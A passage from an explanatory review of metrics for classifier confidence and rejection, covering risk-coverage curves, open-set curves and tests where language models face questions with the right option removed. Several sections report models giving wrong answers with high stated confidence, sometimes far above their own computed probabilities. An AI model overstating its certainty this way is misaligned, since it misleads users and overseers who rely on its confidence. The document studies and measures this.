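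That is a good argument for using AUGRC to summarize ranking, but a weaker one where a single confident error can do great harm. In that case, the user may want to give such errors extra weight, provided the labels are right.

Both areas use the order of the confidences but not their values, so replacing the five values with 0.56, 0.55, 0.54, 0.53 and 0.52 leaves AURC, its excess and AUGRC unchanged. However, the confident error rate at 0.9 falls from 0.20 to 0, and the mean confidence on errors falls from 0.76 to 0.54. If all five values were above 0.99 and in the same order, the areas would again be unchanged, but the confident error rate would be 0.60.

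AUGRC is, however, closely related to the confident error rate. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, the share of errors in the last column is exactly the confident error rate. AUGRC averages this share over coverages, which discards the confidence each point belongs to.

### The open-set classification curve

The risk-coverage curve treats the fox and the misread dog as the same kind of error. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced along with their training methods, keeps known and unknown inputs apart. For each threshold θ it plots two rates against each other:

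$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known inputs classified correctly with } c \ge \theta}{\text{all known inputs}}$$

$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown inputs with } c \ge \theta}{\text{all unknown inputs}}$$

At a threshold of 0.98, the example classifier accepts only the fox, so its correct classification rate (CCR) is 0 and its false positive rate (FPR) is 1/2. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 raises CCR to 2/3 and leaves FPR at 1/2. At 0.70, the classifier also accepts the owl, and FPR rises to 1. Any threshold that accepts a known picture also accepts the fox.

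Unlike the risk-coverage curve, this one doesn't change with the proportion of unknown inputs in the test, since each rate has its own denominator. But it treats a misclassified known input the same as a rejected one. The dog that the classifier called a cat at 0.60 never counts towards either rate. If the classifier's confidence in that answer rose to 0.99, the curve wouldn't change, even though the mistake would now be a confident one.

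The curve is more informative for unknown inputs. The FPR at a threshold of 0.9 is the confident error rate on those inputs, as long as the classifier has no other way to reject them. But published curves usually don't mark the thresholds, so readers can't find that point.

Researchers often also report the area under this curve. Bahavan and colleagues, for example, report gains of up to 4.7% in the area, AUROC and accuracy on lookalike classes. A larger area can come from naming more known images correctly or from rejecting more unknown ones. *GHOST* (2025) criticizes the area because it combines all thresholds, while a working system uses one. It proposes fixing CCR at 95% of the accuracy without rejection and reporting the FPR at that point. In the example, the accuracy without rejection is 0.67, so CCR must be at least 0.63, and the lowest FPR that allows this is 0.5.

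Sometimes the area under the curve can't be computed. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* describes methods that give many images a confidence of 1 to any reasonable precision. No threshold can separate those images, so the curve stops before it reaches low false positive rates.

### Plain confidence in a broad comparison

By 2022, separate groups of researchers were proposing scores to detect misclassified images, unknown classes and general uncertainty, and each group had its own tests. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) used a single measure, AURC, to compare these scores. Their tests included wildlife photographs, tissue samples, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and new classes.

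Plain softmax confidence did best overall. Either it or its average over 50 runs with random units switched off was best or close to best on every ordinary test set and under every changed condition except new classes. Scores designed to detect unknown inputs did better on new classes, mainly when those classes were largely unrelated to the known ones.

A network trained on CIFAR-100 shows the trade-off. Using the largest logit instead of the largest probability lowered AURC from 0.321 to 0.270 when the unknown images came from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. But it raised AURC from 0.070 to 0.088 on ordinary test images, and from 0.533 to 0.544 when the unknown images were house numbers.

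The comparison was also less favourable to ConfidNet, Corbière and colleagues' network for estimating true-class probability. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranked errors better than the averaged confidence did, but the network that produced the averaged confidence made fewer errors. The averaged confidence had the better AURC, which depends on both the ranking and the number of errors.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they depend partly on how the tests were designed. When Jaeger and colleagues tested new classes, they removed misclassified images of known classes, so accepting those images did not worsen a method's result. Traub and colleagues later repeated the comparison on six ordinary test sets, using AUGRC instead of AURC. The top three of the 13 methods changed on five of those sets, so small differences in rank deserve little weight.

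Computers store probabilities with limited precision, and values very close to 1 round to exactly 1. At the usual 32-bit precision, this happened to 82% of a transformer's confidences on CIFAR-10. The probability that a right answer scored above a wrong one was 0.859, and it rose to 0.949 at 64-bit precision with the same network and answers. Researchers can avoid the problem by using higher precision or dividing the logits by a temperature before applying softmax.

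### Two scores with separate thresholds

If plain confidence is good at finding misclassified known images and other scores are good at finding unknown ones, a classifier could use both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, March 2026) proposed metrics for a classifier that accepts an input only if a score for unknown inputs and a score for misclassification each pass their own threshold.

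Their first metric, DS-F1, where DS stands for "double scoring", combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are known and correctly classified. Recall is the share of all known inputs that the classifier accepts and gets right. Then

$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\tau_1,\, \tau_2} \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

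where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two thresholds.

In the five-picture example, accepting the top three pictures gives the best result with confidence alone. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67. Suppose a second score marks the fox and the owl as unfamiliar. The classifier can then accept only the correctly named cat and dog. Precision rises to 1, recall stays at 2/3 and DS-F1 is 0.80.

The second metric, DS-AURC, extends the area under the risk-coverage curve. It redefines coverage as the share of known inputs accepted. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage.

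Li and colleagues tested many scores for detecting unknown inputs alongside confidence. Unknown classes are "near" if they resemble the known ones and "far" if they don't. The table compares confidence alone with the best second score in each column.

| | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-F1, confidence only | 67.42% | 57.03% | 70.55% | 79.05% |
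| DS-F1, best second score | 67.67% | 59.16% | 70.70% | 79.60% |
| DS-AURC, confidence only | 0.202 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| DS-AURC, best second score | 0.196 | 0.313 | 0.226 | 0.077 |

The second score reduced DS-AURC by 15% and 21% on far classes but by only 3% and 6% on near ones. It therefore helps least with the lookalikes that Chen and colleagues tested. The values for near and far classes aren't directly comparable, because both metrics depend on how many unknown images each test contains.

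By construction, two scores can never do worse than one on these metrics. Setting one threshold so low that everything passes gives back the single-score classifier. The metrics are also calculated at the thresholds that work best on the test labels, whereas a developer has to choose thresholds before seeing those labels.

Li and colleagues chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 photographs as the unknown images, then tested on handwritten digits instead. Combining the two scores gave an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for confidence alone. Choosing the thresholds on the test images would have given 31.9% and 27.2%, so the second score's advantage was 1.6 percentage points rather than 4.7. The best confidence threshold fell from 0.927 with the photographs to 0.371 with the digits.

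Better training helped more with near classes than adding a second score did. On CIFAR-100, SURE+, a training recipe that Li and colleagues built from several existing techniques, lowered near-class DS-AURC from 0.202 to 0.173 when confidence was the only score used. It also raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%, so some of that gain came from making fewer errors rather than detecting more.

### Changed pictures of known classes

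CANARY, which Shin and Kim published in October 2026, uses a second score for a different purpose, to find misclassified images of known classes. The score relies on variation in an image's features that has little effect on confidence. CANARY removes the 512 main directions of variation from the features, then measures how far the remainder lies from the remainders of training images in the predicted class. It combines this distance with confidence. Shin and Kim set the weight of each score using unchanged images.

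The tests of CANARY covered 385 conditions, pairing each of five ImageNet networks with 77 kinds of changed image: 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, a collection of photographs that are naturally hard to classify, and a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. CANARY matched or improved on plain confidence in 382 conditions when measured by excess AURC, and in 379 when measured by AUROC. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002, compared with 0.039 for the best competing method.

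The gains were consistent but mostly small. The table gives averages over the 77 kinds of image for three of the networks.

| Network | Excess AURC, confidence | Excess AURC, CANARY | AUGRC, confidence | AUGRC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0582 | 0.0578 | 0.0982 | 0.0980 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0614 | 0.0569 | 0.0961 | 0.0951 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.0875 | 0.0780 | 0.1553 | 0.1533 |

AUGRC here is the share of all images that are undetected errors, averaged over coverages. CANARY helped most on EfficientNet-B4, where it prevented about two undetected errors per thousand images. On ViT-B/16, it prevented one per five thousand images.

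The problem with excess AURC that Traub and colleagues describe matters little in this comparison. CANARY doesn't change a network's answers, so both scores have the same errors and the same ideal area. But the count of 382 out of 385 is weaker evidence than it looks, because 375 of the conditions are corruptions of the same validation photographs and the tests are therefore far from independent.

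Shin and Kim found that CANARY improved AUROC more when plain confidence ranked errors poorly. Of two ViT-B/16 models with different fine-tuning, the one whose confidence ranked errors worse gained 0.42 percentage points, and the other gained 0.08. A developer can therefore estimate from ordinary images whether CANARY is worth adding. But every image in these tests belonged to a class the model could output, so the results don't measure how well CANARY rejects unknown classes.

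### From a ranking to a working threshold

Even with a good ranking, someone has to choose the threshold. Gogulapati did this with a statistical guarantee for a CIFAR-10 network with 92.9% accuracy, aiming for at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong. For each candidate threshold, Gogulapati counted the errors on 1,000 labelled images and computed an upper bound on the true error rate, allowing for the number of candidates tried. Gogulapati then chose the threshold that accepted the most images among those whose bound was at most 5%.

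With entropy as the score, the network accepted 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. The guarantee depends on new images coming from the same population as the labelled ones. A blurred photograph, an unknown object or a scan from another hospital breaks that condition.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both on X-rays from the training hospital, as well as from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs.

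At Stanford, one network's sensitivity to fluid in the lungs (edema) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one of 121 cases. X-rays with edema still usually scored higher than those without (AUROC 0.83), but nearly all the X-rays with edema scored below the threshold chosen at the first hospital, which a ranking metric such as AUROC would not have revealed on its own.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether confidence could identify false positive findings. They measured confidence as how far a network's output was above its threshold. The probability that a correct positive finding had higher confidence than a false one was between 0.61 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. This is only modestly better than chance, but confidence was the best single signal in five of the six combinations of network and site. Adding information from heat maps of the image regions that influenced the network's output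 made no useful difference.

Keeping only the more confident half of the positive findings lowered the share that were false by 6 to 14 percentage points. In Hanoi, one network reported 1,160 positive findings, of which 656 (56.6%) were false. Among the more confident half, 42.1% were false. Discarding the less confident half therefore removed about 412 false findings, but also about 168 of the 504 correct ones. Confidence could help decide which findings a radiologist checks first, but it is not reliable enough to replace the check.

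This is closer to real use than a test on blurred photographs, because the hospitals differ in patients, equipment and the mix of diseases. It still provides no evidence about unknown inputs, because Chapagai and colleagues scored only findings that the networks were trained to detect. If an X-ray shows some other disease and the network reports none of those findings, each of its decisions counts as correct.

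The labels also don't record which X-rays show such a disease, so researchers can't use them to measure how often the networks mistake it for a listed finding, or how confidently. Researchers could measure this by withholding one disease from training and then testing the networks on X-rays that show it, as Chen and colleagues did with birds.

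## Tests of language models with and without a right answer to choose

A language model that has to pick one of the listed options in a multiple-choice question works as a classifier whose classes are the letters A to D. Testers can withhold the right answer by deleting that option, which is much easier than withholding a disease from an X-ray network. They can then measure two kinds of confidence, one computed from the model's probabilities and one written in its answer.

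### Computed and stated confidence

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it gives every possible next token a probability. If P(y) is the probability of writing the letter y next, the computed confidence is that letter's share of the total for all the letters:

$$c(y) = \frac{P(y)}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B}) + P(\text{C}) + P(\text{D})}$$

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) use this formula for classification in *Know When You're Wrong*, multiplying the token probabilities if a label has several tokens. Compared with using the raw probability, dividing by the total improved AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by up to 33.1%.

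Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four letters also discards information. Suppose A has a probability of 0.30, and B, C and D have 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The other 0.60 belongs to tokens other than these four letters, such as "None". The computed confidence in A is 0.75, although the model had a 0.70 probability of writing something else. On a question with no right option, the discarded 0.60 may be the most useful information.

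When a model states a confidence such as "95%", it generates that number as a likely continuation of the text, and the number need not match the probability of its chosen letter. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared several ways of getting a confidence from six open models. They presented each of a question's four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Three of the four are wrong, so a model that always stated 100% would have a calibration error of 0.75. The chat version of Qwen3 30B came close, with 0.68. The error was 0.19 when they instead used the probability that the same model would call the answer true.

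They also found that models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own than in the same answer from a user. The difference averaged 18 percentage points for stated percentages and 16 for the probability of "true". A confidence percentage stated right after a choice may therefore be high partly because the model just made that choice.

Training also affects computed confidence. Xie and colleagues argue that training on example texts pushes probabilities towards real frequencies, whereas reinforcement learning keeps moving probability to whatever earns a slightly higher reward. Further training on examples after reinforcement learning cut a small Qwen3 model's average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034.

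### Medical questions with the right option removed

In August 2026, Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models on 500 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. The models first answered with all four options present and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. The table uses their confidence level of 0.8.

| Right option present | Error rate | Mean confidence, all answers | Confident error rate | Confident share of errors |
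|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2% | 0.81 | 3.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 21.6% | 0.91 | 18.0% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.4% | 0.90 | 24.8% | 84% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 25.0% | 0.91 | 22.2% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.2% | 0.99 | 49.8% | 99% |

They then replaced the right option with "insufficient information", which counted as abstaining, and put it in a random position.

| Right option removed | Abstention rate | Mean confidence, all answers | Mean confidence on errors | Confident error rate | Confident share of errors |
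|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.69 | 0.62–0.85 | 18.6% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.86 | 0.78–0.94 | 42.8% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.87 | 0.80–0.93 | 42.4% | 67% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 15.6% | 0.97 | 0.96–1.00 | 82.8% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 76.0% | nearly 100% |

The mean confidence on errors is given as a range because the published averages include abstentions. For GPT-5, the lowest possible value is (0.691 − 0.192)/0.808, or 0.62, which assumes that every abstention had a confidence of 1. The highest possible value follows from the confident error rate, since only 18.6% of the questions led to errors with a confidence of at least 0.8.

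Tahermazandarani and colleagues report an error rate of 79.8% for LLaMA-3, which is inconsistent with their other figures because it is lower than the model's confident error rate. The table instead gives 84.4%, which follows their formula by counting everything except abstentions as errors. The difference may come from outputs that named no valid option.

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made far fewer confident errors. If a doctor checked every answer with confidence below 0.8, 93 of GPT-5's 404 errors would go unchecked, compared with 214 of GPT-4o's 309. But the doctor would probably have more answers to check with GPT-5, because its confidence was also lower on ordinary questions.

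Removing the right option raised GPT-5's confident error rate from 3.4% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's rate more than doubled, but the confident share of its errors fell from 83% to 69% because its total errors grew even faster. Someone who looked only at that share would conclude that GPT-4o did better without the right option.

Lack of medical knowledge can't explain most of these errors. GPT-5 answered 82.8% of the questions correctly when the right answer was among the options, and chose a wrong option on 80.8% when it was missing. At least 63.6% of the questions must therefore be in both groups, which is at least 77% of those GPT-5 had answered correctly. The corresponding minimum for GPT-4o is 51%.

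Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions. The strongest warning said that the information might be insufficient and told the model to answer cautiously. They conclude that such warnings make no meaningful difference, which is a little too strong for GPT-4o-mini. Its mean confidence fell only from 0.90 to 0.86, but its confident error rate fell from 24.8% to 16.2%, presumably because many of its confidences were just above the cut-off.

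On the questions without a right option, LLaMA-3's stated confidence averaged 0.97, but the probability of its chosen letter averaged 0.28. With four options, the highest letter probability is at least 0.25, so with an average of 0.28, at most 5.5% of its answers could have reached 0.8. Using the computed letter probability as the confidence would lower its confident error rate from 82.8% to 5.5% or less, with no change in its answers.

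The 0.28 is suspicious because a model that answers three quarters of ordinary questions correctly shouldn't give the letters almost equal probabilities. The probabilities may come from the wrong place in its output. GPT-4o's two averages were much closer, at 0.86 stated and 0.88 computed. GPT-5 wasn't checked this way because OpenAI's interface didn't provide the probabilities.

### Insufficient information or no right option

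The abstention option, "Insufficient information", does not mean the same as "none of these". A question that asks for the capital of Australia but omits Canberra from the choices still contains all the information needed to answer it, so a model could reject the abstention option as literally false. This might help explain why GPT-5, the most accurate of the five models, abstained so rarely, although the experiment can't confirm it.

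Some of the wrong options may also be defensible. Many medical questions ask for the best treatment or the most likely diagnosis. If the best treatment is removed, the second best is arguably the right choice among those left. Counting it as an error then overstates the error rate, and high confidence in it may be reasonable.

The test also can't show how many right answers would be lost by offering the abstention option, because the option appeared only when the right answer was missing. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) measured this loss by adding "Unknown" to questions that have an answer. On true-or-false questions, the three models tested chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions, including medical ones, results barely changed. The loss might therefore have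 been small in the clinical study, but a good abstention test should include answerable questions with the same option.

Kim and Jung (2026) avoid some of these problems in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They used 1,118 mathematics questions, after filtering out those where another option might be valid or ambiguous. They deleted the correct answer from the ten options and told the models to abstain if no option was valid. For each model, they also separately scored the questions it had answered correctly in all three earlier runs. The table gives results for some of the models they tested.

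| Model | Accuracy with right option | Wrong choices without it | Wrong choices on questions solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 11.6% of these questions, compared with 80.8% in the clinical study. The two studies differ in subject, filtering and instructions, and Kim and Jung also asked the models to reason step by step, so it's hard to say what caused the gap. The subject or the choice of questions probably matters, because GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 46.5% of a smaller set of questions from several fields under the same instructions.

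The wording of the instructions also affects how often a model chooses wrongly. When the instructions mentioned only the penalty for a wrong choice, Gemini 3.0 Flash made wrong choices on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. Telling it that there might be no valid option reduced this to 9.1%.

Changing the size of the penalty had almost no effect. A right answer earned 4 points, a wrong one cost 1 and abstaining scored 0. If an option has a probability p of being right, choosing it earns an average of

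$$4p - (1 - p) = 5p - 1$$

points, so choosing it pays if p is above 0.20. With a penalty of 0.5 the limit is 0.11, and with a penalty of 2 it is 0.33. GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong choices stayed at about 13% for all three. Either its probabilities rarely fell between those limits, or the penalty had little influence on its choice.

### Newer tests of abstention

Four of the five models in the clinical study date from 2024, and OpenAI has since followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Newer models still choose many wrong answers. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the right answer and allowed "none" as a response. On one benchmark, eleven models gave false answers at rates from 12.0% to 97.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate there and on all of the paper's other benchmarks, where its rate ranged from 17% on a reading test to 54% on hard medical questions with images.

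These rates, like Kim and Jung's, don't take confidence into account. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to combining such rates with confidence. It covers 23 models, including "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. One test replaced the right option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Another kept the right option and added one for abstaining. Most models, including some of the most accurate, had trouble with both tests.

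Du and colleagues also computed confidence by asking about each option separately and dividing its probability of "yes" by the total for all the options. In their example of a patient with appendicitis, the four diagnoses get 0.84, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, so the confidence in appendicitis is 0.84/0.90, or 0.93. For Jev, one of the decision models, this confidence was a better guide to which answers to keep than the confidence from choosing among all the options at once.

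Like softmax, this division hides how low all the values are. Probabilities of 0.04, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 would also give a confidence of 0.93, so the probabilities before the division would be a better basis for rejection.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) directly measures how abstention relates to confidence. It told models that some of 1,000 four-option questions might have no correct answer, though all did, and offered a fifth option for abstaining. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the probability of abstaining, given the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. The curve gives the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. Repeating the test with the correct options removed would show whether models then abstain at the same confidence, or give wrong answers because their confidence stays too high.

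### Legal questions

When a right answer is available, an error can come from missing knowledge or poor reasoning, and low confidence can still warn the user. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three assistants on 60 Indian contract law cases through their consumer apps. Each assistant gave a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10, and errors given a confidence of 9 or more counted as confident.

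| Assistant | Errors | Confident errors | Confident error rate | Confident share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 57% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 64% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 100% |

ChatGPT's confident error rate was less than half of Perplexity's, mainly because it made half as many errors. The two assistants were about equally likely to be confident when wrong. In contrast, a threshold of 9 would not have caught any of Meta AI's errors.

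The rates come from only 60 cases, so their 95% intervals are wide, roughly 3% to 16% for ChatGPT and 8% to 26% for Perplexity. John and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have raised the assistants' confidence, since it told each one to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

One case was closer to a question with no right option. It depended on whether a 2018 law applies to older contracts, which remained unsettled after India's Supreme Court recalled its earlier ruling. Meta AI answered as if the point were settled and gave a confidence of 10. A good answer would have pointed out the uncertainty, but the prompt gave little opportunity to do so.

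### Questions about a folder of documents

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models in September 2026 on 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, asking each question three times. The models searched the folder, wrote an answer and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. The same measures apply here, although this isn't strictly classification because the models had no options to choose from.

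Sánchez's "CW%", short for "confident wrong", can mislead because it counts every wrong answer a model gave before its search budget ran out, regardless of confidence. For Qwen3.8-Max, CW% is 26.0%, but only 4.1% of the model's answers were wrong with a confidence of 90 or more. The table shows the measures recomputed for the full folder from Sánchez's published accuracy in each confidence band, with 90 as the threshold.

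| Model | Error rate | Confident error rate | Confident share of errors | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 19.5% | 5.7% | 29% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 21.1% | 17.9% | 85% | 18.6% |
| Fable 5 | 22.1% | 7.4% | 33% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 26.0% | 4.1% | 16% | 6.6% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 26.0% | 17.9% | 69% | 21.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 32.5% | 17.1% | 53% | 20.4% |

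The three measures of confident errors have the same numerator, the number of wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 90. For GPT-5.6-sol, that number is 22, which is 17.9% of all 123 answers, 85% of the 26 errors, and 18.6% of the 118 answers given with a confidence of at least 90.

The ranking of the models depends on the denominator. GPT-5.6-sol has the second-lowest error rate, but its confident error rate is tied for the highest, and the share of its errors that are confident is clearly the highest. Muse-Spark and Gemini have higher error rates than GPT-5.6-sol among confident answers. Qwen makes more errors than GPT-5.6-sol but has the best result on all three measures of confident errors.

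For answers in the 90 to 100 confidence band, GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 98 and its accuracy was 81%, compared with 94 and 93% for Qwen. Qwen's confidence was also useful when the task got harder. Its errors doubled from 16 to 32 when it was given the full folder instead of only the relevant documents, but the number of errors with a stated confidence of 90 or above stayed at five.

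Sánchez also plotted the confidence of each wrong answer. Of the 167 wrong answers with a confidence score, 120 (72%) scored 80 or above, 86 (51%) scored 90 or above, and only 15 scored below 50. The models had no separate way to abstain, so a low score was the only available warning that an answer might be wrong.

All these figures are uncertain because the automatic grader rejected some right answers for their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers at 80 or above fell from 72% to about 50%. Sánchez therefore doesn't rank the models, and the table is better evidence of how much the denominator matters than of which model is safest.

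### Models that judge hallucinations

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had six models decide whether a text contained a particular kind of error, such as a false fact or a contradiction. Each of the 9,852 test items had a right answer among the two choices.

They report that the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 88% of its decisions and 69% of its errors. The two figures would be about equal if its confidence were unrelated to its errors. Clef, a decision model, had confidence that high on only 25% of its decisions and 10% of its errors. This is a proportionally larger drop, so clef's high confidence was relatively better at avoiding errors.

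Liu and colleagues also report each model's rates of missed errors and false alarms. These rates and the number of items of each kind can be used to calculate approximate error rates, and from those the other measures.

| | gpt-6-sol | gpt-6-luna | clef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions at 0.9 or more | 88% | 65% | 25% |
| Error rate | about 20% | about 30% | about 26% |
| Confident share of errors | 69% | 47% | 10% |
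| Confident error rate | about 14% | about 15% | about 3% |
| Wrong share of confident decisions | about 15% | 23% | about 10% |

The ranking again depends on the denominator. Confident errors make up a larger share of all errors for gpt-6-sol than for gpt-6-luna, OpenAI's cheaper decision model. They make up about the same share of all decisions for both models, and a smaller share of confident decisions for gpt-6-sol. Liu and colleagues point out that gpt-6-sol wrote down its own estimate of the probabilities, whereas the decision models returned theirs directly, so some of the difference may come from how each model expresses its confidence.

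If a person checked every decision made with confidence below 0.9, about the same number of errors would get through with gpt-6-sol as with gpt-6-luna. But the person would have to check only 12% of gpt-6-sol's decisions, compared with 35% of gpt-6-luna's. Far fewer errors would get through with clef, but the person would have to check three quarters of its decisions.
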